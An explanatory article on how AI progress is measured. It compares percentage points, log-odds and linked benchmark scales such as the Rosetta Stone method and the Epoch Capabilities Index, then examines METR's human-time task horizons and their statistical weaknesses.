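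All three problems can distort the apparent rate of progress, especially when they differ between measurements. In Zhai and colleagues' runs, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 9 points more than Claude Opus 4.5 on the original HLE and 8 points more on the corrected exam. By the formula, the gap should have grown to about 12 points, but the newer model had also done better on the faulty questions, perhaps because many of them were still answerable or because it had been exposed to the answers. Comparing the older model's original score with the newer one's corrected score would give a gain of 17 points, about twice the gain on either version of the exam.

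## How can tests of different difficulty be put on one scale?

Suppose model A scores 90% on an old test and 10% on a new one, and a later model B scores 97% and 30%. The gain is 7 percentage points on the old test and 20 on the new one, so the new test seems to show almost three times as much progress. Comparing the percentage drop in mistakes is equally correct, but it shows more progress on the old test. B makes 70% fewer mistakes than A on the old test (3 per hundred questions instead of 10) but only 22% fewer on the new one (70 instead of 90).

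Percentage points make progress look small when scores are high, and relative changes in error rate make it look small when scores are low. A model that goes from solving 1% of problems to solving 5% has become five times as likely to succeed, but its error rate has fallen only from 99% to 95%, a relative drop of about 4%.

Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. They are symmetric around 50%, so a score of 50% has log-odds of 0, 90% has 2.20 and 10% has −2.20.

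| | Old test | New test |
|---|---|---|
| Score of model A | 90% | 10% |
| Score of model B | 97% | 30% |
| Gain in percentage points | 7 | 20 |
| Fall in the error rate | 70% | 22% |
| Log-odds of model A | 2.20 | −2.20 |
| Log-odds of model B | 3.48 | −0.85 |
| Gain in log-odds | 1.28 | 1.35 |

The two gains are almost equal in log-odds, because the ratio of right answers to wrong ones has risen a little under fourfold on each test.

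The S-shaped curve explains why this unit is useful. Rearranging its formula gives

log-odds of the score = a × (C − D)

where C is the model's capability, D the test's difficulty and a its slope. Subtracting one model's log-odds from another's on the same test leaves a × (C of model B − C of model A). The difficulty has dropped out, so two tests with the same slope should show the same gain in log-odds even if one is far harder than the other. The slope hasn't dropped out. If the new test were twice as steep as the old one, it would show twice the gain for the same improvement in capability.

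### Trouble near the ceiling

Log-odds stretch the ends of the range, which magnifies the effect of small flaws in a test. Suppose 2% of the old test's official answers are wrong, and a model never matches a wrong answer by luck. The highest possible score is then 98%. Out of every 100 questions, model A missed 8 of the 98 it could have got right, and model B missed 1. The gain in log-odds from A to B becomes 2.15 instead of 1.28. The table repeats the calculation for other error rates.

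| Wrong official answers | Gain on the old test | Gain on the new test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.28 | 1.35 |
| 1% | 1.58 | 1.35 |
| 2% | 2.15 | 1.36 |
| 2.5% | 2.78 | 1.36 |
| 3% | infinite | 1.36 |

Errors barely affect the new test's gain, which would rise only to 1.44 even if 20% of the test's answers were wrong. Few benchmarks have error rates known to within a percentage point, so an estimate of progress that depends on scores above 95% is fragile.

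Guessing causes a similar problem for low scores on multiple-choice tests. Correcting for guesses on a four-option test lowers a raw score of 50% to 33%, and its log-odds from 0 to −0.69.

Chance also matters more when scores are near 0% or 100%. On a test of 200 questions, the standard error of a 30% score is 0.15 in log-odds, compared with 0.41 for a 97% score, although the 97% score has the smaller error in percentage points. *A Benchmark Is a Sensor* uses a simplified curve to convert scores on the hardest tier of FrontierMath into values on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). A score of 50% converts to 161.6, give or take 0.75, and a score of 95% converts to 176, give or take 4. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on that tier, which would put it above 176, but its index value from all its benchmarks is 166. The model is unusually good at mathematics, and the simplified curve is least accurate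 near the top, so it's hard to tell how much each contributes to the gap.

### Linking tests through shared models

Linking places different tests on one scale by combining many score comparisons. It uses the gap between two models' scores on the same test to measure how far apart the models are, and the gap between one model's scores on two tests to measure how far apart the tests are in difficulty.

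In the invented example from the first section, the year-2 model scores 88.1% on the easy test and 26.9% on the middle one. These scores are log-odds of 2 and −1, so the middle test is 3 units harder than the easy one. The year-4 model scores 73.1% on the middle test and 11.9% on the hard one, or 1 and −2 in log-odds, so the hard test is 3 units harder than the middle one. The hard test is therefore 6 units harder than the easy one, although neither model needed to take both. If the year-6 model takes only the hard test and scores 50%, its capability is 6, which is 4 units above the year-2 model's, even though the two models have no test in common.

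This chain is simple because every test in the example has a slope of 1. The slopes of real tests are unknown, and estimating them requires at least two models that took the same pair of tests. In data that Epoch AI published in 2025, GPT-4.1 solved 38% of the problems in the mock mathematics competition and 6% of those in FrontierMath's Tiers 1–3. GPT-5, at medium reasoning effort, solved 87% and 25%. The log-odds rose by 2.39 on the competition and 1.65 on FrontierMath. Based on these two models alone, the competition would be about 1.4 times as steep as FrontierMath.

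In the same data, some pairs of tests have few or no models in common. About 40 models, counting different reasoning settings separately, have scores on both the competition and FrontierMath. Only five have scores on both the competition and GSM8K, the older test of school word problems, and none has scores on both GSM8K and FrontierMath. The five models all scored at least 82% on GSM8K and at most 7% on the competition. GPT-4 scored higher than the small model Llama 3.1 8B on GSM8K (92% to 82%) but lower on the competition (1% to 3%). Taken literally, these results would mean that better models do worse on one of the tests. A reliable link between GSM8K and FrontierMath therefore has to go through tests in other subjects too.

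### The Rosetta Stone method

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, by Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, applies this idea to a large collection of published results. The method resembles item response theory, which testing experts developed to compare students who had taken different exams. Item response theory normally uses answers to individual questions, but many developers publish only total scores, so Ho and colleagues treat each benchmark as one big question with a score between 0 and 1.

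The dataset combined scores from Epoch AI's test runs and outside sources, and included only models with results on at least four benchmarks. If a model had several scores on a benchmark under different settings, the dataset included only the highest. This left 1,324 scores, covering 179 models and 38 benchmarks. Testing every model on every benchmark would have produced 6,802 scores, so about four-fifths were missing.

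The S-shaped curve needs a capability for each model and a difficulty and slope for each benchmark, or 255 numbers in total. A program starts with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, and predicts all 1,324 scores from them. It then adjusts the numbers to minimize the sum of the squared prediction errors plus a mild penalty on extreme values. The calculation takes a few seconds.

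The scores can't determine all 255 numbers. Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty would leave each prediction unchanged, because only the difference between them matters. Doubling them all and halving every slope would also leave the predictions unchanged. Ho and colleagues therefore fixed the scale by setting the difficulty of WinoGrande, the old test of common sense, to 0 and its slope to 1. One unit is thus the improvement that would raise a model's WinoGrande score from 50% to 73%. This choice is arbitrary, and using a different benchmark made little difference to the results.

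On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60, GPT-4o 1.77, GPT-4.5 2.09 and GPT-5 2.65. A score means little by itself, so Ho and colleagues suggest comparing differences in score with the gap between two familiar models. For example, OpenAI's o1-mini, at 2.16, is about half a "GPT-4-to-GPT-5 jump" better than GPT-4. They also relate the scale to the length of tasks that models can complete, which has more natural units.

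Frontier models improved by 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67), about the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. The ten best models at the time were within about 0.2 units of each other, or four to five months of progress at that rate.

The method did not use release dates, so it didn't assume steady progress. The estimate was also robust to changes in the set of tests. When Ho and colleagues dropped random groups of benchmarks and repeated the fit 100 times, the median was 0.54, with a 95% range of 0.43 to 0.64. The starting date mattered more. Their main estimate uses data from 2023 onwards, and including the sparse earlier results lowered the rate to 0.42.

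Another check compared benchmarks whose scores AI companies advertise with ones they don't. If companies trained specifically for the advertised benchmarks, or published only flattering results, models should look more capable on those. Among benchmarks from 2024 or later, the difference was 0.12 units, or less than three months of progress, and could easily have been chance. But the comparison included only 19 benchmarks, so it could have missed a moderate amount of such tuning.

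### Where the estimates are weakest

Ho and colleagues warn that they have probably overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks. Few models had done well on those tests, so nearly all the scores came from the flat lower part of the curve. If every model scores about 2% on a benchmark, it could be slightly too hard for them and have a steep slope, or much too hard and have a gentle one. Researchers can't tell which from the scores until some model reaches the middle of the range.

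Faulty questions also make a benchmark look harder than it is. If models could get no credit on the 42% of FrontierMath problems that Epoch AI later corrected or removed, a model able to solve half of a sound version would have scored 29%. The curve would have placed the benchmark's difficulty well above the model's capability, even though the two were equal. The true distortion was probably smaller.

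The method's central assumption is that one number can describe a model's capability. This works fairly well, as the curve accounts for 86% of the variation in scores, with a typical error of about 10 percentage points. That is accurate enough to tell GPT-4 from GPT-5, but on any one test, rival frontier models often differ by less than this error.

The errors also follow a pattern. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repairs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than its overall capability predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which tests how well models work out where a picture was taken, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Gemini models did better. Ho and colleagues cite Greg Burnham, who found a second dimension in the scores that he called "Claudiness", meaning strong coding combined with weak vision and mathematics.

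Models with the same index value can therefore perform quite differently on a single test. In Epoch AI's data, Claude Opus 4.1 without extended reasoning and o3-mini at medium effort both have an index value of 138.6, but Claude solved 40% of the problems in the mock competition and o3-mini solved 64%.

Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Correlations* reports an average rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. The median correlation between a benchmark and the index was 0.90, with a range of 0.46 to 0.96, but the index is calculated from those same benchmarks. Some of the agreement also reflects time, because if newer models are better at nearly everything, their scores on unrelated skills will rise together.

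Krakauer found signs that the shared factor has weakened. On four older tests, it explained 92% of the variation among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 64% among those released from September 2024 on, when reasoning models appeared. However, the later group had only four models, and the best models had passed 90% on all four tests by the end of 2024. When scores bunch near the ceiling, more of the remaining variation is noise, which would lower the percentage even if models hadn't become more specialised.

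### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI continuously updates a version of the scale called the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Its *Overview* lists 41 benchmarks as of June 2026. According to the *Overview*, Google DeepMind funded the Rosetta Stone paper, but the index is Epoch AI's own product.

The index uses the same S-shaped curve but fits it differently. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes a Bayesian model, which estimates a range of plausible values for every capability, difficulty and slope instead of a single best one. Each AI model's published value is the average of its range, with an interval that has a 90% chance of containing the true value if the assumptions hold. Epoch AI fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so those two have no uncertainty of their own, and the interval for any other model describes its position relative to them. Judging by the same two models,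 one unit on the Rosetta Stone scale corresponds to roughly 24 points on the index.

A model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to get a value. Once it qualifies, all its scores count, including those near 0% or 100%. The rule excludes models that took only tests far too hard or too easy for them. Epoch AI therefore has to keep adding difficult benchmarks, or the best new models would no longer qualify.

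ARC-AGI, a collection of abstract puzzles, and WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning problems, have the same estimated difficulty, 145.4. Comparing them shows the effect of the slope.

| Index value | Expected score on WeirdML (slope 0.08) | Expected score on ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |
| 162 | 79% | 97.0% |
| 166 | 84% | 98.7% |

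The first three rows are Epoch AI's, and the last two come from applying the same formula to the index values of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. The predictions for ARC-AGI are very close to the 97.5% and 98.5% that OpenAI reported, though almost any strong model would score above 95% on it by now. The improvement from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra should raise the WeirdML score by about 5 percentage points.

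The index's new fitting method also gives more weight to gaps between predicted and actual scores near 0% and 100%, because it assumes less random variation there. The original least-squares fit weighted a 3-point gap the same anywhere in the range. The change is sensible if scores near the ceiling really are more stable, but it also makes the index more sensitive to wrong official answers. If those errors keep a model that should score 99% from getting above 96%, the model will look weaker than it is, unless the fit compensates by giving the benchmark a gentler slope.

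Epoch AI refits the whole scale whenever it adds results, so a model's value can change even if nobody has retested it. Epoch AI cautions that a company can tune a model for particular benchmarks, which would inflate its value. Epoch AI's own test runs reduce the risk of relying on scores that companies have selected, but they don't prevent tuning.

Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains that the separate indexes for mathematics and software engineering take each benchmark's difficulty and slope from the general index and re-estimate only the models' capabilities. These indexes can be used to compare models within one field, but not to determine whether AI has improved faster in software than in mathematics, because the procedure keeps the fields on the same overall scale.

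### Is the scale evenly spaced?

Epoch AI describes the index as linear, meaning that a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. If so, it would be an interval scale, and people could use it to judge whether progress is speeding up. Critics object that the even spacing comes from the assumed curve and that the scores alone don't support it.

The objection is easiest to see with a different curve. Suppose a test's score follows

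score = K / (K + M)

where K is a model's capability and M is the test's difficulty. A model whose capability equals the difficulty still scores 50%, and a far more capable one still approaches 100%. The table applies both curves to the middle test from the first section, for which M is 20.1.

| Year | Score (%) | Capability with the S-curve | Capability with the other curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.7 | 0 | 1 |
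| 1 | 11.9 | 1 | 2.7 |
| 2 | 26.9 | 2 | 7.4 |
| 3 | 50.0 | 3 | 20.1 |
| 4 | 73.1 | 4 | 54.6 |
| 5 | 88.1 | 5 | 148 |
| 6 | 95.3 | 6 | 403 |

With the S-curve, capability grows by one unit every year. With the other curve, it multiplies by 2.7 every year, and the last year's gain is about 150 times the first year's. Both curves predict exactly the same scores, and this also holds for the easy and hard tests if M is set to 1 and 403 respectively. No amount of further testing could show which curve is right, because one scale is the exponential of the other. Both scales rank the models and the tests in the same order, but progress is steady only on the S-curve's scale.

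Defenders of the index can reply that the S-curve is a reasonable convention and that similar curves give similar results. Ho and colleagues tried a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%, and it fitted the real scores about as well, accounting for 86.8% of the variation compared with 86.4% for the S-curve. The worked example helps explain why the choice matters so little. Using a straight line amounts to adding up the percentage points gained on all three tests, and that total is between 31 and 33 points every year. The distortions nearly cancel because the next test is in its steep part as one flattens out.

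That cancellation depends on the tests being evenly spaced and having curves of similar shape. Linking allows each benchmark its own difficulty and slope but assumes that the curves are otherwise the same. There is no strong reason to expect chess puzzles, science questions and week-long programming tasks to share one shape. If older tests contained a few very hard questions and newer tests had none, scores on the older tests would rise more slowly near the maximum. The fit would then misestimate how much capability the last few points on those tests represent, and the error would carry over to every test linked to them.

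Benchmark makers also choose their tasks with current models in mind. If they focus on skills that the newest models have just acquired, the scale will gradually come to measure those skills, and the newest models will look better on it. This matters for judging whether progress sped up in 2024, when many new reasoning tests appeared along with the first reasoning models.

Schools met much the same problem when measuring children's progress over many years. No single mathematics test suits both an eight-year-old and a fourteen-year-old, so test makers give neighbouring grades some questions in common and link the tests in a chain. The results for the same children then depend on the statistical method. Some methods show yearly growth slowing as children get older and others don't, and the gap between strong and weak pupils can widen or narrow with age. The subject also changes from arithmetic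 to algebra, so the top and bottom of the scale don't measure quite the same skill. School testers have thousands of pupils answering each question, while Ho and colleagues had only 179 models, with an average of about seven scores each.

Despite these objections, the scale shows which of two models is more capable overall, even if they share no benchmark, and how much capability a one-point gain on a saturated test represents. It is much less reliable for comparing the sizes of gaps that are far apart. When Ho and colleagues included older data, the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 came to 0.6 units and the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 to 1.0, although many people had found the later step less impressive. They suggest that the many releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 made the change less noticeable, and that the estimates for older models are unreliable. A unit may also represent a different increase in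 capability around 2 on the scale than around 1.

### Scores without a natural unit

A more basic criticism is that most benchmark scores have no natural unit. The score is the share of a mixed collection of tasks that a model completes, so it depends on how many tasks of each sort the designers happened to include.

Imagine two well-designed programming tests with 100 tasks each. The first has 20 easy, 60 medium and 20 hard tasks, and the second has 40, 20 and 40. A company's current model can do only the easy tasks, its next model can also do the medium ones, and the one after that can do them all. On the first test, the two new models gain 60 points and then 20, so progress seems to slow to a third of its earlier pace. On the second test, they gain 20 points and then 40, so the pace seems to double.

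Critics who make this argument still accept benchmarks as a rough way to rank models or to record when AI first managed something. They object to using scores to calculate how fast AI is improving, extend trend lines or claim that AI is halfway to some goal. For those purposes they prefer quantities that have meaning outside the test, such as the time a task takes a person, the money an AI agent earns or the amount of work people get done with AI's help. A win rate in a game is also meaningful, but only for that game.

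Combining many benchmarks fixes part of this problem. In the example, if other tests showed that the medium tasks were close together in difficulty, a linked scale would treat the first test as steep in that region, and the 60 points would count for less. But one curve with a single slope can't reproduce every arrangement of tasks, and distortions that many benchmarks share won't average out. Twenty tests that all reward the same kind of reasoning may provide only as much information as a few independent ones. Ho and colleagues acknowledge the related flaw that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would give it about twice the influence on the results, even though the questions and answers would be the same.

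### Question by question, or skill by skill

Working with individual questions would remove the flaw related to splitting benchmarks, and Ho and colleagues recommend it as a next step. The obstacle is that many developers don't publish their models' answers to each question.

Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, had such data for more than 4,000 openly available models on six benchmarks. They compared six possible structures, including one general ability, a separate ability for each benchmark, and a mixture of the two. They tested each structure by using it to predict answers they had held back. The mixture did best overall. Given one right answer and one wrong one, it assigned the right one a higher probability of being correct 95% of the time, compared with 90% for a single general ability. So there is a general ability in these data, but each benchmark also measures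 something specific that a single scale leaves out.

Hardy and colleagues also found that some questions remained related after they had accounted for the models' abilities. Item response theory usually assumes that no such relationship remains, so it underestimates uncertainty when one does. Many of their 4,000 models were modified copies of a few originals, so the sample was less varied than its size implies. The sample came from a public leaderboard for open models, and closed frontier models may have a different structure.

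Putting people on the scale shows the limits of a single number even more clearly. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab added human results to the Rosetta Stone data, treating groups of people as if they were models. With all 38 benchmarks included, the average person ranked above experts. Average people had mostly taken tests of common sense and simple visual puzzles, which are easy for humans but were hard for AI, while experts had mostly taken difficult science tests. The ranking became sensible only after the researchers removed eight benchmarks. When they instead filled in missing scores with plausible values, most of the expert groups moved back above the average person, so gaps in the data caused much of the problem. Still, the scale measures how hard tests are for AI models, and the order would be different for people.

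*A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), from the same group, replaces the single scale with four. In its model, each benchmark draws on four skills to different degrees, and a strong skill can make up for a weak one. After looking at which benchmarks belonged together, the researchers named the skills fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities, and "legacy QA", which covers older question-answering tests. The four-scale version predicted held-out scores much better than a single scale. But the comparison included human results, which a single scale handles badly, so the advantage may be smaller for AI models alone.

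The extra detail required extra assumptions. Only 6% of the possible scores were available, and repeated runs produced different sets of skills until the researchers specified that experts are at least as good as non-experts at everything, and that a new release is likely to improve on the previous one in its family. With these assumptions, the runs agreed on the four skills, but four of the ten runs still placed the human groups differently. The assumption about new releases also makes this version less suitable for testing whether models improve over time, at least on skills with few scores. Nobody had run the tests that best define the "legacy" skill on a frontier model since mid-2024, so the newest models' positions on it come mostly from that assumption.

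Another approach, published in *Nature* in 2026 by ADELE's creators, Zhou and colleagues, defines a set of basic abilities in advance instead of trying to discover them in the scores. The *ADELE technical blog* argues that statistical searches for hidden skills depend too much on which benchmarks are included and may not predict how a model will do on new kinds of tasks. With a predefined list, adding a benchmark can't change what the scale measures, but someone has to choose the abilities, and that choice can be disputed.

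## Is human working time a better measure of difficulty?

METR measures a task's difficulty by how long a skilled person takes to complete it. The scales in the previous section mostly infer difficulty from AI models' scores, so adding or dropping benchmarks can change the estimates. Working time is a familiar unit that doesn't depend on AI, and it applies equally to a three-second task and an eight-hour one.

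### Timing people and models

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the method with 170 tasks from three suites.

| Suite | Tasks | Time a person needs | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWAA | 66 | 1 to 30 seconds | Single steps of a developer's work, such as picking out a script from four file names |
| HCAST | 97 | 1 minute to 30 hours | Varied software tasks, such as fixing the input files of a molecular simulation (9 minutes) |
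| RE-Bench | 7 | 8 hours | Research engineering in machine learning |

METR hired professionals with about five years' experience on average to attempt the tasks, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI models. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts. If three people succeed in one, two and four hours, the geometric mean is two hours, the cube root of 1 × 2 × 4. The researchers had no human times for 21 of the tasks, so they estimated those lengths themselves.

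Each model then attempted each task about eight times. Every attempt counted as a success or a failure, and on tasks with graded scores METR set the pass mark at the level of human performance. For each model, the researchers fitted the curve

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t)))

Here t is the time a person needs, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The model's results determine h and β. When t equals h, the chance of success is 50%, so h is the model's 50% time horizon. The formula is the S-shaped curve from the first section, with log h as the capability and log t as the difficulty.

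A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the model works. AI models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems also don't make a 1,000-hour task, because a thousand people could solve them in parallel.

### Reading off the horizon

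Suppose a model completes 80% of half-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks. Its odds of success are 4 to 1 on the short tasks and 1 to 4 on the long ones, so they fall by a factor of 16 over four doublings of length. On METR's curve, every doubling divides the odds by the same factor, so in this example each doubling halves them.

| Task length for a person | Odds of success | Chance of success |
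|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 1 hour | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| 2 hours | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 4 hours | 1 to 2 | 33% |
| 8 hours | 1 to 4 | 20% |

The 50% horizon is two hours and the 80% horizon is half an hour. If the next model has a 50% horizon of eight hours and an equally steep curve, it should complete 80% of two-hour tasks. A real fit uses results from more than a hundred tasks, and the curve only approximates them.

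Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. GPT-5's 80% horizon was 25 minutes and its 50% horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes, according to METR figures that tdo (2025) quotes in *tdko's Shortform*.

### From two seconds to a working day

The 50% horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for o3 in 2025, a 3,300-fold increase, or almost 12 doublings. No single percentage score could have covered that range. Over that period, the frontier horizon doubled every 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. The 80% horizon doubled every 204 days.

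Success rates jump between the SWAA tasks, which all take less than a minute, and the longer HCAST tasks, although the curve assumes a smooth decline. Kwa and colleagues therefore also calculated the 2023–2025 trend without the SWAA tasks. Growth was about 20% faster than in the full results since 2019, and they judged the two trends consistent.

METR (2026) released version 1.1 of the suite in January 2026. It has 31 tasks that take people at least eight hours, up from 14, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at about 196 days, but the estimate for the period since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, which raises yearly growth from 4.6-fold to 6.9-fold. The new estimate of 131 days is just inside the old confidence interval of 129 to 211 days, so the difference may be partly noise. Still, the choice of tasks seems to affect the apparent rate of progress,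 even when difficulty is measured in human working time each time.

### Running out of long tasks

A month after the release, METR (2026) reported that version 1.1 was already nearly saturated. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, says this is why the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon extended to 66 hours. Of 19 software engineering tasks estimated to take people more than eight hours, the model solved 14 at least some of the time and four reliably. With so few tasks that the model usually failed, a curve that crosses 50% at 40 hours fits the results almost as well as one that crosses at 12. The lengths of the longest tasks were also more often guessed than measured.

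With so little data, small details of the calculation can change the estimate noticeably. METR first put Opus 4.6 at 14.5 hours, then lowered this to 12 after correcting a mistake in its regularization, a penalty that discourages extreme values in the fit.

In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of 16 hours or more, and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, replied that the model had reached the test's limit only at a 50% success rate, with plenty of room left at 80% or 95%. This is partly right. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by Naam, puts the model's 80% horizon at about four hours, well within the range of METR's tasks. But very high success rates are harder to measure. METR says that a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, all very short, and a few broken tasks could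 distort it badly.

Adding longer tasks requires much more human working time. For the original suite, people spent 2,529 hours on more than 800 attempts. Getting three successful attempts at each of 30 month-long tasks, at 167 working hours a month, would take about 15,000 hours, or six times as much, even if every attempt succeeded. In the original study, only about half of the attempts on the two longer suites succeeded.

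METR's November 2026 update, by Kinniment and colleagues, uses a new task suite. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the suite includes more open-ended tasks and tasks estimated to take people far longer than those in the original. Some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but models do worse on tasks that require judgment than on coding. When models had to design new AI evaluations, METR's staff found none of the designs clearly useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Working time is a less natural measure for tasks like these, because someone who finishes quickly may have done a worse job.

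### Whose working time?

People differ greatly in how long they need for the same task. On a small set of repairs to METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. The AI models did about as well as the contractors' times would predict, but worse than the maintainers' times would predict. A task that counts as two hours in METR's suite might take someone who knows the code only 10 or 20 minutes. METR accepts this and recommends treating its times as those of a new hire or freelancer.

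In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that the human times come from a very small, biased sample of METR's peers. The sample is thin for the longer tasks. On HCAST and RE-Bench, METR had 286 successful attempts, or three to four for each task that people had timed. But if people in general take twice as long as METR's sample, every task's length and every model's time horizon would double, and the growth rate would stay the same.

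*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to see how much errors in the human times could affect the results. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons were much less certain. If METR's testers were systematically faster or slower than typical professionals by as much as individuals differ, every horizon would shift by a factor of 2.3. Accounting for failed human attempts raised horizons by 28% to 47%, because METR's averages leave out people who gave up or ran out of time.

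The growth rate could still be biased if METR gave the hardest tasks to its best people. Those tasks would then look too short compared with the easy ones, so METR would underestimate the horizons of recent models, and real growth would be faster than it reports. ErnestScribbler couldn't test this without more data from METR.

### Clean tasks and messy ones

METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear goals and automatic checks. Witkin considers many of them too contrived to be good evidence about real work. None involves cooperating or competing with other AI agents, and few have severe consequences for a mistake. Kwa and colleagues listed these differences themselves and rated the longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the situation changes while the model works. Models did worse on messier tasks of the same length, but improved at a similar rate on the more and less messy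 ones. This supports the trend in time horizons more than the horizons themselves, though even METR's messier tasks are less messy than most office work.

Results on research tasks at OpenAI suggest that messiness may affect growth too. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October 2026, the success rate of AI agents rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Fitting METR's curve through the middle of each range gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October. Both are far below the 16 hours or more that METR measured for Mythos Preview, but the increase amounts to a doubling every five months, close to METR's recent trend.

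The same calculation gives an 80% horizon of about 13 minutes in March and 16 in October, so it hardly grew. These figures are rough because they extend the curve to tasks much shorter than those used to fit it. Naam, who adjusted OpenAI's data for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools, also gets 16 minutes, and reports about nine minutes for similar data from Google. METR expects horizons at different success rates to grow at the same pace, as they did on its own tasks, but at OpenAI they apparently didn't. One reason might be that researchers hand over more difficult work as models improve, which would hide some of the progress.

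METR found similar exponential growth in other fields, but very different horizons. It expects horizons to range over several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work, so it warns that a two-hour horizon doesn't mean a model can do everything a person can do in two hours. On WeirdML, the test of unusual machine-learning problems, horizons doubled about every five months and were almost four times as long as on METR's suite.

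The way people estimate task lengths can also affect the measured growth rate. When Kwa and colleagues applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, horizons doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days on their own tasks for models from 2024. The SWE-bench times were estimates of how long an engineer familiar with the program would need. Kwa and colleagues suspect that these estimates were especially low for easy repairs. That would make horizons too short for early models, which could do only easy repairs, and make later progress look faster than it was. Contamination, which OpenAI later found evidence of on this benchmark, may also have contributed.

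### Hours and ability

Time horizons agree quite well with the linked benchmark scales. Ho and colleagues found that capability on the Rosetta Stone scale explains 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. Frontier models improve by 0.55 units a year on this scale, which corresponds to their time horizon doubling about every four months, or once every 0.18 units, roughly.

By that conversion, the 1.05 units between GPT-4 and GPT-5 should lengthen the horizon about 53-fold. Timothy B. Lee quotes METR estimates of 4 minutes for GPT-4 and 3 hours for GPT-5, a 45-fold increase. The match is good, but the test is weak because the conversion comes from METR's results. Naam cites a similar rule of thumb that a gain of about five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) doubles the 80% horizon.

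The conversion is much less reliable beyond the tasks METR has measured. GPT-6 Astra is 16 points above GPT-5 on the ECI, which would make its 80% horizon about nine times as long, or just under four hours. But Mythos Preview had already reached four hours that spring, and GPT-6 Astra is probably more capable. Using Anthropic's internal version of the index, Benjamin Todd estimated that the best available models can complete tasks that take people 30 to 40 hours. The estimates may assume different success rates, but a tenfold difference suggests that the conversion is imprecise.

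The conversion also shows how the same progress can look either steady or explosive. Capability that rises by 0.55 units every year is growing linearly, while a horizon that doubles every four months grows eightfold in a year. METR's curve doesn't settle which description is better. With the slope used in the worked example, it simplifies to

chance of success = h / (h + t)

This is the alternative curve from the previous section, with time in place of capability and difficulty. Hours have a meaning outside the test, but that doesn't mean the step from one hour to two is the same size as the step from one day to two.

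Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, examined whether equal multiples of human time are equal steps for AI. He analyzed results for 26 models on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises evenly with human time. Among tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly any harder for AI. Outside that range, difficulty rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of time. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

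This makes some past progress look less impressive and some recent progress look more impressive. Most of the increase from GPT-4's 4 minutes to o1's 40 minutes falls in the flat region, while almost all of the increase from o1 to Opus 4.6's 12 hours falls outside it.

METR found that, for models released up to March 2025, an exponential curve fitted the horizons much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which would rise towards infinity at a fixed date. METR also sees no sign of the slowdown that an S-shaped trend would require. These comparisons are good evidence that horizons have grown exponentially, but they don't show that ability has grown exponentially too.

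An employer who wants to know whether a model can take over a day's work may care only about the hours, not how much the model's ability had to improve to reach them. Forecasters also need to know how much improvement each doubling in task length requires, because the next doublings could be easier or harder than the last. Someone who can manage a six-month project probably needs few new skills for a twelve-month one. But longer projects also depend more on judgment, and models showed weak judgment in METR's newest tests.

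### Are long tasks hard because they are long?

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Toby Ord proposed a simple explanation of METR's results. If a model has the same chance of making a fatal mistake in every minute of human working time, its success rate halves each time the task gets longer by a fixed amount. A model that completes half of all one-hour tasks would complete a quarter of two-hour tasks and an eighth of three-hour tasks.

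The theory predicts an 80% horizon about three times shorter than the 50% horizon, because 0.5^0.32 is 0.8. METR found that it was four to six times shorter. Later analyses fitted curves in which the risk of failure can change during a task. According to *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026), Ord concluded that year that the risk probably declines as the task goes on.

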